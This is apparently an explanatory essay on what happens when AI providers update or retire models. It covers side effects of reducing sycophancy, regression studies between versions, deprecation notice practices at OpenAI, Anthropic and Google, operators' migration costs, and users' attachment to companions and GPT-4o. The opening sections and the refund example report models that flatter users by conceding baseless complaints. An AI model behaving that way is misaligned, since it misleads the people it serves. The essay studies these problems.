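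Shapira and colleagues then set 1,000 of the billions of weights in each of two small open models to zero, using only examples of sycophancy to choose which ones. The models became less sycophantic, but they also accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and tools. Their scores on ordinary tests of reading, factual recall and coding hardly changed, so a provider that relied on those tests would have missed the side effect. Providers don't normally retrain models by deleting weights, and a large model may respond differently. Shapira and colleagues think targeted training could probably separate the two behaviours, but regard this as an open problem.

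Other repairs have different side effects. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) examined three models in which a router divides the work among sub-networks called "experts". Steering the router away from the experts linked to users' beliefs reduced the influence of a user's opinion by 23% to 41%, but it also lowered scores on a standard set of maths problems to 68% to 85% of their original level. Telling the models to answer objectively changed less, but it made them more sensitive to the user's opinion.

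These studies measured side effects that researchers had thought to look for. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, tried to find the others. One language model reads answers from before and after an intervention and describes how they differ. Another then uses the description to tell apart new, unlabelled answers. They applied this method to knowledge editing, which rewrites particular facts in a model, and confirmed a difference in about 41 of 135 groups of prompts on personality and beliefs. The differences were slight. On average, the description let the second model rank an edited and an unedited answer correctly about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most readers would not notice a shift of that size, but it could still affect software that looks for a particular phrase.

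### A fix that empties the refund queue

Suppose the retailer's assistant handles 10,000 billing complaints a month, of which 2,000 involve a real overcharge. (The figures are invented.) The model looks up the billing record and writes a reply. A small classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, then sends the case to the refund team if the reply concedes a mistake. The retailer trained the classifier on past replies, in which concessions nearly always began with "You're right".

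The old model agrees with customers too readily, conceding 2,400 of the 8,000 baseless complaints. The provider retrains it to agree less. As in Shapira and colleagues' experiments, the new version also gives less weight to tool results, so it sometimes overlooks an overcharge that appears in the billing record. It words half of its concessions differently, with openings such as "The record shows two charges", and the classifier misses those.

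| Cases per month | Old model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Real overcharges the model concedes, out of 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,600 |
| Baseless complaints the model concedes, out of 8,000 | 2,400 | 400 |
| Real overcharges that reach the refund team | 1,900 | 800 |
| Baseless complaints that reach the refund team | 2,400 | 200 |

The provider considers the correction a success because baseless concessions have fallen by five sixths. The retailer may also be pleased, because its refund queue has shrunk from 4,300 cases to 1,000. But 1,100 customers a month who are owed money no longer reach the people who would pay them.

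The classifier accounts for 800 of those customers. The retailer can get them back by retraining it on the new replies, and could fairly ask for a few weeks to do this. The other 300 result from a defect in the correction itself. The retailer might reduce that number with a better prompt, but only the provider can repair the model. A retailer that wanted the old version back for some other reason could blame the provider for all 1,100, and the provider would struggle to dispute this because it has never seen the classifier.

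### Measuring regressions between versions

In an early study of updates to commercial models, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared two dated snapshots of GPT models in 2023 and found that their behaviour had changed. In 2024, Echterhoff and colleagues at Apple proposed MUSCLE, a form of training that reduces "negative flips", answers that were right before an update and wrong after it. The models in both studies are long out of date.

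Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July and August 2026. They gave each model the same 900 items: 500 questions on graduate-level knowledge, 100 on olympiad mathematics and 300 tests of following instructions. Only the model's name in the request changed. They sent each item to each model 50 times, because a model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time.

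They counted an item as reliably changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test indicated that the change was unlikely to be due to chance. To check the method, they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and repeated the analysis each time. At least 95% of the shuffles produced no false changes.

| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score, in points | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
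|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every comparison showed both gains and losses, including those for a direct move from GPT-5.4 to Sol. An operator that looked only at the average would have welcomed the first upgrade, although it reliably worsened performance on 8.3% of the instruction items. Testing each item once per version would not have helped much either, because a single trial could not confirm any of the 457 reliable changes that Xu and Wu found across all their comparisons.

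The instruction test has a strict score and a loose score, which ignores certain surface differences in format. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by only 0.04, so almost all of the decline was in formatting. The number of replies that failed on format alone rose from 771 to 1,352 out of 15,000. A person reading the replies might not mind, but software like the insurer's would fail because it expects each column of a table in its place.

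In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) studied models that grade a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3. Yu and colleagues kept the prompts fixed, swapped in successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama models, and compared the grades with those of human assessors. They counted a regression whenever the older version matched the human grade and the newer one did not.

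When the prompt asked for the grade directly, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini produced a regression rate of 28.0%. Yu and colleagues describe this as a share of the older model's correct grades, but it must be a share of all grades. The older model matched the human grade 56% to 60% of the time, so losing 28% of those matches could lower accuracy by only about 16 points, but it fell by 20 to 22. The newer model therefore got wrong nearly half of the grades that the older one had got right.

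A second prompt has the model first rate how well the passage answers a set of specific questions. With that prompt, the same upgrade had a regression rate of 11.5%, and overall accuracy rose. Two operators using different prompts could have made the same upgrade and honestly reported opposite results, so a provider can't tell from such reports alone whether the new version is worse.

If operators could predict which answers an update will make worse, they could check those by hand. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested possible warning signs on five updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These signals were the new model's confidence in its answer and several measures of how much the old and new versions disagreed. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler maths, while measures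 of disagreement helped more often with harder maths and code. No signal was best for every task or every update, and combining them rarely improved on the best single one.

Confidence also worked much less well when Sheng and Lu included questions that the old model had answered incorrectly, which operators often cannot filter out in live use. On one multiple-choice test, the chance that it ranked a regression above another answer fell from over 80% to about 60%. Most of these signals also require access to a model's internal values, which makes them harder for customers of closed models to use.

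Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. This produced a clear gain in only one of the three cases they discuss, where the improvement was 1.8 percentage points. The remedy also requires keeping the old version in service, which defeats the purpose of a correction if the old version is dangerous.

### Whether better models will end the dependence

The problem may fade as models improve. A better model needs less careful prompting, should keep to a requested format more reliably, and makes almost no errors on many tasks. In line with this, Yu and colleagues found a regression rate of only 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash with the direct prompt. Xu and Wu rejected several well-known tests because too few questions gave varying results (on one, only 2 out of 30 did), so the rates they report are probably too high for work that models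 already do almost perfectly.

The low Gemini rate probably reflects the small size of the update more than the quality of the model. Google released versions 3.5 to 3.8 within three and a half months, each with modest changes. Even so, a rate of 2.3% means 23,000 new errors in a million grades, or about 5% of the grades the older version got right.

In Xu and Wu's figures, the share of items that reliably changed, for better or worse, was about the same in the second upgrade as in the first. It went from 13.2% to 12.0% in knowledge, from 23.0% to 24.0% in mathematics and from 19.7% to 20.0% in instruction following. Sol, the newest of the three models, had the lowest strict score for following instructions. Neither study tested GPT-6 Astra, so its regression rate could be lower. But removing a serious fault may require a provider to change even a very capable model a great deal.

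Regression rates also leave out software's reliance on behaviour other than correct answers. The retailer's classifier missed 800 valid claims in which the model's reply was right but worded differently. Many Excel worksheets would break if Microsoft corrected the program's calendar. A provider can disrupt software that relies on its model's existing behaviour by improving the model, and a better model is likely to attract more operators, each with its own parsers and tests.

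## Version pinning, retirement dates and the cost of migration

Operators can't reliably predict which answers an update will make worse, so it is reasonable for them to pin a version they have tested. Pinning also benefits the provider, because customers will invest more in a model that doesn't change. However, a known fault remains in use until the operator switches versions or the provider shuts the snapshot down.

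Sometimes the newer version is the faulty one. In a 2026 forum post titled *Gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-12-15 still truncates final sentences; 2025-03-20 is being deprecated*, an operator that converts text to speech complained that OpenAI's December 2025 snapshot often cut off the end of a recording. The request succeeded and returned audio, so the operator's software received no error. The operator had stayed on the March snapshot, which OpenAI planned to shut down on 23 July. Developers in *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, saw that snapshot disappear from the list of retirements and then reappear. In August OpenAI listed it as already shut down, but by November it listed the snapshot as usable until 6 January 2027. Either OpenAI changed its plan or one of the lists was wrong; either way, operators would find it hard to plan a migration.

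In April 2025, Ted Sanders of OpenAI acknowledged that some regressions were unavoidable and said that the company did not want to make developers swap models every few months (quoted in Willison, 2025). He was discussing o3-mini, which he said OpenAI might retire once most developers had happily moved to its successor. OpenAI announced the retirement a year later and set the shutdown for October 2026. Sanders mentioned no threats from customers, but a provider that wants to keep its customers may keep an old version running while many of them still prefer it. Any faults in that version then persist too, unless they are serious enough to outweigh the customers' preference.

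### What OpenAI promises and what it has done

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three months for specialised variants, such as those for its coding tool Codex. Previews may get as little as two weeks. The exception for safety or compliance applies to all of these periods. In August 2026 OpenAI promised as much notice as reasonably possible in such cases, but by mid-November it had removed that promise from the policy.

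The exception matters because notice protects operators but also prolongs a fault. Suppose a snapshot gives 20 people a day harmful advice that its successor would not give. Sixty days' notice would allow another 1,200 cases, and six months' notice about 3,660. Operators would get more time to rewrite their software, but the delay would harm the people who receive the advice and those around them.

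The table compares some recent notices from OpenAI with its minimums.

| Model | Notice given | Shutdown | Days | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 | 6 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 182 | 3 months |
| GPT-5.5 Cyber preview | 5 November 2026 | 1 February 2027 | 88 | Possibly 2 weeks |
| GPT Image 2 | 10 November 2026 | 10 February 2027 | 92 | 3 months |
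| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots, including the mini versions | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 | 6 months |

OpenAI met or exceeded its minimum in every row except the last. The GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots are neither previews nor specialised variants of the kinds OpenAI gives as examples, yet their users got half the promised time. OpenAI's schedule gives no reason, so it is unclear whether the company was relying on the safety and compliance exception. A developer publicly complained on 30 October about the missing notice, and by mid-November nobody had replied. (Whether a customer could enforce the longer period is a question of contract.)

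The notice period listed for GPT Image 2 meets the minimum partly because OpenAI changed the minimum. In June it gave about six months' notice for several older image models. Between August and November it added image models to the category with a three-month minimum, and then it gave GPT Image 2 three months' notice.

Operators with fine-tuned models have fewer options. From 6 January 2027, even active customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs on OpenAI's self-service platform, and their existing fine-tuned models will still shut down when the base models do. In *Deprecation notice*, one developer listed the OpenAI models that would outlast the retirements announced by July 2026 and marked four of them as open to fine-tuning. All four are among the models that shut down on 14 January. An operator that has fine-tuned one of them will therefore lose its model eight days after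 it loses the ability to fine-tune another on that platform.

OpenAI says that developers can in some cases keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity, meaning computing power reserved for them. It refers them to its sales team and publishes no price. An operator facing an expensive migration would pay a lot for this, and the theory of hold-up predicts that the provider could charge accordingly. If OpenAI offered the same option for a model with a known fault, the customers best able to pay could keep using the faulty model.

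A model's retirement date can also depend on which company provides it. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, schedules GPT-5 for retirement on 6 February 2027, eight weeks after OpenAI's date, and the last GPT-4o snapshot for 1 October 2026, more than three months before OpenAI's date.

Operators also set retirement dates for their own customers. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) gave Copilot users 25 days' notice that the coding assistant would drop the model on 1 June. OpenAI kept GPT-4.1 available to developers for another seven months, so at least one large operator stopped offering the model long before it had to.

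### Anthropic's floors and Google's rerouting

Anthropic's minimum notice period is 60 days, a third of OpenAI's, and the company stays close to it. It gave 62 days' notice for Claude Sonnet 4 and 60 for Claude 3 Haiku. It also publishes a date before which it will not retire each model in service. For Claude Haiku 5.5 that date is 7 October 2027. Such a guarantee may be more useful for planning than a longer notice period. But the date for Claude Haiku 4.5 passed in October 2026 with the model still active, so its users could receive a 60-day notice at any time. Anthropic has also committed to preserving the weights of retired models. It could therefore bring one back, but the commitment doesn't help an operator whose requests are already failing.

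Google publishes the earliest possible shutdown dates for its generally available Gemini models, and these dates can change. In a post titled *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models for gemini-2.5-flash and gemini-2.5-pro*, one operator pointed out that both models were due to shut down on 17 June 2026 while their successors were still previews. A calendar from TecAdmin (2026), a site for system administrators, later gave the date as 1 December.

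By then Google was retiring some models by automatically redirecting their requests to other models. On 8 October 2026 it deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. TecAdmin reported that Google did the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. The quickest case is Gemini 4 Argon, which became generally available on 13 October. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, Google deprecated Argon on 1 December and said that from 15 December requests for it would go to Gemini 4 Carbon, at Carbon's prices. An operator that chose Argon on its first day could use it for nine weeks and had two weeks' notice of the change.

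Google does not do this everywhere. Tech Dev Notes (2026) carried Google's notice that the Imagen 4 image models would shut down after nine weeks, and told developers to migrate their code. On Google's separate cloud platform, requests to a retired model typically fail with a 404 ("not found") error, according to Google Cloud. Shutdown dates can also differ between the two platforms. *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, written by an operator, reported no shutdown date for that model on one platform and 20 October 2026 on the other.

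Rerouting turns a pinned name into an alias when the model is retired. This removes a dangerous fault effectively, because every application gets the corrected model on the same day, even those that nobody maintains. It also exposes every operator to the new model's other changes. The retailer whose classifier missed refunds after an update would see a shorter queue but no error. For a routine retirement, a failed request may do less damage, since it gives the operator a reason to check its software.

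### When applications actually move

A long notice period helps only if operators use it. To see whether they do, Kim searched public code on GitHub for changes, made between 2024 and September 2026, whose descriptions named a retired model or service from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The search found 22,555 changes in 17,703 projects, and Kim matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement. Of these, 3,933 concerned models that had already shut down, and Kim used them to measure timing.

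Two graduate researchers independently read a sample of 300 matched changes, with equal numbers from each provider and from before and after shutdown. Only 62% were migrations away from the retired model. The others included changes that updated a list of models or moved an application to that model. Kim reweighted the main results to allow for this.

After that adjustment, an estimated 82% of migrations came after the shutdown date. Kim's claim that these applications had already started to fail goes further than the evidence. The two readers classed 40% of the real migrations made after shutdown as repairs to a working service, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a breakage, and 14% as tidying. That means roughly a third of all migrations were repairs made after the model was shut down.

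| Provider | Migrations made after shutdown | Breakage in migrations made before shutdown | Breakage in migrations made after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 89% | 42% | 63% |
| Google | 64% | 33% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 66% | 4% | 19% |

The breakage figures come from the changes that the researchers read, so the samples are small. Google's 33% is based on about a dozen migrations. The replacement model may have caused some of the breakage before shutdown, because newer models sometimes reject settings that the old one accepted.

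Kim attributes the differences between providers mainly to notice. The best evidence comes from OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building chat assistants, where only 13% of migrations were late after a year's notice. But moving off it meant rewriting code instead of changing a model's name, and Kim acknowledges that this may also have encouraged planning. In the other cases, between 59% and 97% of migrations were late after roughly six months' notice, compared with 79% to 97% after about 60 days. Across 13 retirements, longer notice was moderately associated with fewer late migrations, but the association narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A year's notice may change what operators do, but there is little sign here that six months' notice does much more than two months'.

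Firm dates at least focus developers' attention. In the week after three of Anthropic's shutdowns, fixes rose to 25 times their earlier weekly level. Google moved the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026, and developers made 23 to 29 migration changes a week from February to July, with no rush at either date.

Only 27% of late fixes arrived within a month of shutdown, and 55% within three months. Some developers may not have noticed the problem, since in 14 of the 180 real migrations the researchers identified, the software had failed silently, catching the error from the missing model and returning something else, such as an apology or an empty result. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

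These are public projects whose developers named the retired model when they described the change. Large companies mostly keep their code private, and many have staff to track retirements and an account manager at the provider. Kim found that popular projects were as late as obscure ones, but popularity is a poor measure of the resources a bank or an insurer has. The study also misses projects whose owners abandoned them when the model was retired.

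A late migration doesn't mean that anyone refused to migrate. A developer who discovers a 404 error in March may never have read the retirement email, let alone decided in January to hold out for better terms. Kim's data show inattention and lock-in but can't show whether hold-up occurred. To detect hold-up, researchers would need to know which operators asked for an extension, what they threatened and what they got.

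Inattention still delays the correction of faults much as resistance does. If most operators stay on the old version until the provider shuts it down, releasing a repaired model does little for their customers during the notice period, and the shutdown date largely determines when the fault goes away.

### What a migration costs

Most of the migrations that Kim found were small. The median migration added six lines of code for applications that relied on prompts alone, 63 for those with tools or agents, 155 for those that retrieve documents and 693 for fine-tuned ones. These counts leave out most of the work of testing. In 94% of all migrations, the developer edited the program itself because they had written the model's name into it. Code that already went through a layer designed to make models interchangeable was no more likely to migrate on time.

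Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Migration*, describe moving between models at their own company, Tursio. Its software lets employees search company databases in plain English, and each question triggers an average of 33 calls to a language model. Tursio built it on GPT-4-32k in 2023. OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would retire the model, and Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview. OpenAI then gave three months' notice for that model, and Tursio moved again, to GPT-4.1.

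Tursio's old prompts passed all the tests on the original model, 97.3% of them on GPT-4.5-preview and 98% on GPT-4.1. Among the failures, GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added messages that Tursio's parser could not read, and both newer models mistook a column called TIMES_LATE for a measure of time. Tursio rewrote its prompts with explicit rules and examples, and some grew from a few lines to a page. GPT-4.1 then passed all the tests.

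Tursio's first migration took a couple of months. The company then built a test set of 110 questions based on its customers' real queries, and a routine for finding and rewriting the prompts that fail. Tripathi and colleagues say this cut the time to a couple of weeks. This is one company's estimate of its own method, and some of the saving may have come from experience or from a pair of models that was easier to migrate between. Still, it suggests that much of the work in a first migration is finding out what the software depends on. An operator that has already done that work has less to lose at the next retirement, and a weaker case for a long delay.

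Providers seldom lose customers by retiring a model. After OpenAI's notice of April 2026, one developer in *Deprecation notice* threatened to move to Mistral, a French AI company, or to Chinese or open models rather than fine-tune with OpenAI again. Another objected that many people had spent a disproportionate amount of time on their fine-tuned models. Yet in Kim's sample, only 8% of the migrations that named a destination went to a different provider, while 16% added a second provider. Developers whose applications had broken were no more likely to leave. They may have stayed because the provider's next model was good enough or because leaving was too much trouble. Either way, a small operator's threat to leave gives a provider little reason to soften a retirement. Kim's data cannot show whether the same holds for a customer that brings in a large share of the provider's revenue.

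### Testing before the switch

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that operators write down what they need from a model and adopt an update only if it passes a separate test for each kind of risk. With separate tests, a good average cannot hide a failure in one area. An operator might require at least 95% of database code to work, every reply to follow the required format and no reply to contain a security flaw.

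Chishti and colleagues tried the idea by hand on seven Claude models, running 25 prompts three to five times each through the web interface. Code for databases and logins stayed mostly stable between versions, but responses to tasks with a strict output format did not. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one answer in JavaScript instead of Python, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they take as a sign that Anthropic had silently changed something. It could equally be chance, since there were few runs and they also saw identical prompts pass once and fail the next time. The trial shows that such tests can find problems, but not how often updates cause them or how strict the thresholds should be.

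An operator can hold back an update that fails its tests only while the old version is available. If the tests still fail when the old version is shut down, the operator must accept the new model or stop its service, and where Google reroutes requests, the switch happens automatically. Until then, the tests can keep a faulty model in use. An operator that checks table layouts and billing rules, but not flattery, will reject an update that removes the flattery but moves a table column. It can avoid this by also testing for the known fault and by running the tests on the version it already uses.

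## How users become attached and what a change costs them

Suppose a man has talked to a model every evening for a year. He has told it about his divorce and his health, and he has learned how to phrase a question to get the sort of answer he likes. If the provider replaces the model, he can open another within a minute, but he will have to repeat much of what he told the old one and relearn much of how to phrase his questions. An operator that has to change models can rewrite its prompts and rerun its tests, but he has no test set for checking the replacement.

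Harvard's D3 Institute lists four signs by which psychologists recognise attachment: a person wants to stay close to someone, feels distress at separation, turns to them for comfort and draws confidence from them to get on with life. The institute also reports that the researcher Julian De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four.

The man can repeat his personal facts to another system, and some of his prompting skill will still work there. Working habits are harder to transfer. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a creative professional who had treated GPT-4o as a business partner and called its removal without notice a huge blow. That loss resembles that of the retailer, whose prompt compensated for one model's tendencies.

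A companion's persona may not carry over to a new model at all. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, cite research showing that people judge whether someone is still the same person mainly by moral character and personality, and propose that users judge chatbots the same way. If so, a correction that changes the model's tone can end the relationship for the user even if the provider keeps every stored conversation. One person in Lai's sample had named the companion Rui and wrote that the companion was no longer Rui without GPT-4o.

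### Where the comparison with a firm's investment breaks down

Suppose the evening conversations are worth $50 a month to the man, and starting again with a rival's model would be worth $20. The $30 difference is his quasi-rent. If the rival charges the same, the provider could raise its price by nearly $30 before he left. So far he is like the printing-press owner, and his attachment weakens his bargaining position.

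A single user who grieves over a change to an AI system still has little leverage over its provider. Cancelling the subscription would hurt the user more than it would hurt the provider, and a grieving user may not be trying to bargain at all. Users acting together have more leverage, particularly when their distress embarrasses a provider that has spent years building its reputation.

The comparison with operators also fails because the reason for protecting their investment does not apply to users' attachment. A binding promise to operators is useful because it encourages them to invest more. Users do not plan their attachment the way operators plan investment, and more attachment is not always better. A promise never to change a companion's personality might encourage the dependence that a later correction has to undo.

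Finally, how much of an AI companion a user can take elsewhere depends partly on what he thinks the companion is, whereas the scrap value of the steel dies for a car door doesn't depend on what their owner believes.

### Replika and Soulmate

Researchers first studied such losses in apps built for companionship. Replika sells a chatbot that can act as a friend, partner or spouse. On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Users who tried to start it now received replies asking to change the subject. Seven weeks later, the company let people who had joined before February restore the old behaviour. The regulator was concerned about minors, so whether this weakened the correction depends on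 how well the age checks worked.

De Freitas and colleagues compared 12,793 posts from Replika forums before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update, so the removal probably caused the reaction. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a Harvard working paper in which posts about mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. Applied to De Freitas and colleagues' sample, those shares would be about 4 posts before the change and 63 after it. The increase is serious, though these posts were still a small share of what users wrote.

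In a separate survey, De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things for good. Users rated how much they would mourn each loss out of 100, giving their Replika 64, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47. They expected losing their Replika to disappoint them no more than losing a favourite app. Mourning therefore seems to differ from strong annoyance with a product, at least among the committed users who answer surveys on Replika's own forums.

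Another companion app, Soulmate, shut down later in 2023. In *Deletion, Departure, Death*, Banks (2024) collected written answers from 58 of its users in the days before and after the shutdown. Most described the loss as a death, literal or metaphorical. Banks told Scientific American that the users she talked to knew the chatbot was not a real person but still considered their feelings about the connection real. A few users were only disappointed, according to Syracuse University's iSchool, where Banks works.

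Most of Banks's respondents saved their companion's persona to recreate it on another platform. Lai, summarising the study, explains that people tried this when they thought of the companion as portable, and grieved its death as permanent when they thought it belonged to the app. Those who thought it was portable had less to lose from the app's shutdown, though everyone had the same software.

### What the Keep4o posts contain

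The largest body of evidence concerns GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. After OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, users campaigned on X under the hashtag #keep4o. They continued after OpenAI restored the model and through its retirement from ChatGPT in February 2026.

Lai collected 1,482 English posts made by 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 13% showed instrumental dependency, meaning the writer relied on the model for work, and 27% showed relational attachment. Only 6% showed both.

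Lai then used word lists to examine when people went from expressing sorrow to making claims about their rights. Of the 31 posts that described the change in coercive terms such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6% also made claims about rights. The rate was 14.9% among the 1,410 posts with little or no language about lost choice, and about the same in a middle group of 41. The language of grief and betrayal varied little between the groups.

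This supports the distinction between loss and bargaining, because users who felt bereaved were not especially likely to complain of coercion. But the evidence is weak, because the striking figure comes from 16 posts, perhaps by fewer than 16 people, and someone who writes "forced" may already have been thinking about rights. Lai calls the result suggestive. It is too weak to show that a provider could prevent protest simply by offering a choice.

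In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) gathered far more material, with 61,846 original posts by 6,270 authors in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Of these, 57,419 were clear enough to classify, and 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing a change to it. A post could count under two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of the relationship | 36.7% |
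| Style and quality of responses | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and the legitimacy of the decision | 29.3% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalised support and a history of working together | 11.4% |

Only 2.32% of the classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives or ways to move. Lai likewise found few accounts of migration and suggests that users who could not imagine their companion elsewhere turned to protest because leaving made no sense to them. Lai draws on Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving) and voice (staying to complain).

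The hashtag alone could produce much the same pattern, because people who had happily moved to another model had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o. Wu also gave each post only one main theme, so a post that mentioned a rival in passing would count under a different theme. The 2.32% reflects what campaigners chose to write about and is weak evidence of how many GPT-4o users found a substitute.

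In 46% of the posts that made a demand, campaigners wanted OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions, and in 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o kept or restored. They sought compensation or another specific remedy in barely 1%, so they were generally not asking to be paid to accept the change. But if a model is faulty, a demand to keep it obstructs the correction more directly than a demand for money would, because the provider can pay compensation and still withdraw the model.

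Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model at issue, to classify the posts. So far Wu has checked its reliability only for the reasons, by comparing one human reader's labels on 200 posts with those of a panel of five models. Agreement ranged from moderate to good. The exact percentages may change, but the spread of reasons is probably real.

Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August 2025. Attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Part of the gap arises because nearly a third of the English posts were jokes, memes or otherwise impossible to classify. Without such posts in either group, the figures are 91% and 56%.

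Naito attributes the difference between countries to a more interdependent sense of self in Japan, but differences in who uses X in each country could also explain it. One person and a language model coded the posts. Naito reports their agreement as 0.82 after correcting for chance, but they disagreed on 27 of the 150 posts. That is 82% agreement before any correction, so the corrected figure must be lower.

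Naito also argues that once users are attached, a provider can no longer easily make safety changes. This is plausible and fits the theory of sunk investment. But posts from two days of protest can't test it, because they show how people felt, not which changes the provider then found too hard to make.

### How common attachment is

None of these samples shows how many users are attached to a model. Lai found attachment in 27% of posts, and Naito found it in 58% across both languages. In Wu's much larger collection, about 15% of classifiable posts gave trust or the relationship as a reason. That collection includes about one author for every 80,000 of the 500 million people whom OpenAI counted as weekly ChatGPT users in spring 2025. Most attached users presumably never posted, so the share of users who are attached could be higher than this ratio.

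*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, from 2,028 British adults chosen to match the census. A third of them had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Most used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. Using a chatbot for support does not amount to attachment, so 33% is too high an estimate of how many people would grieve for one. The daily users are more likely to grieve, and 4% of a large population is still many people.

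Kirk and colleagues then ran an experiment with the same people. They made five versions of an open model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, by directly adjusting its internal activity. They randomly assigned each participant to talk with one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The warmer versions claimed to have feelings and experiences and expressed a personal interest in the user.

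Participants who talked to the warmer versions felt 6 points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and the typical commercial model released in 2025 was not far below that level of warmth. Participants at first found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. After a month, the warm versions had not measurably improved participants' emotional or social health.

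Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person developed this pattern. For people who also discussed emotional matters, they estimate one more for every 11.

At the end of the study, 44% of the participants who had used the model for weeks chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to it once, although Kirk and colleagues did not assign people to the two groups at random. Sadness at parting rose mostly in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose daily access, so some of it was a reaction to losing access rather than to the weeks of use.

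Participants with the colder versions found them more engaging as the month went on, which is somewhat reassuring for a provider that wants to make a model less warm. But no participant had a warm model replaced with a cold one, which is the change the Keep4o campaigners objected to.

### Whether the newer models had less empathy

Many campaigners claimed that GPT-4o's successors lacked its empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with 14 scripted conversations, whose users included a lonely pensioner and a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm. They ran each conversation five times with each of GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and an automated judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

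Empathy scores averaged 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for the newer GPT-5-mini, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was better at noticing a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) and slightly worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). In the self-harm conversation, GPT-4o's score for noticing the crisis fell to 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

The finding about crises matters most for correction, because it suggests that some users were defending a model that was more likely to miss a danger to people like them. The finding about empathy is weaker than the title implies. Keeman and Keeman instructed every model to be warm, which could hide a difference in how warm each is by default. They tested GPT-5-mini through the API, but the August protest was about GPT-5 in ChatGPT. The scores cluster so near the top of the scale that they may not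 reflect a difference users would feel. Keeman and Keeman did not check the scores against human experts, and the first author's company owns the scoring tool.

If a user finds his new model cold, even a perfect empathy score wouldn't mean he is wrong. The new model can be as kind as the one he was attached to and still not replace it for him.

### Benefit or product of the fault

There is a good case for protecting these relationships. De Freitas and colleagues cite studies in which Replika users reported less loneliness and fewer suicidal thoughts, and another that found companion apps reduce loneliness. Wu points out that large organisations can use contracts to limit their exposure to a model change, while individuals bear the loss with no say in the decision. Banks adds that people may go through such grief without support if others dismiss it.

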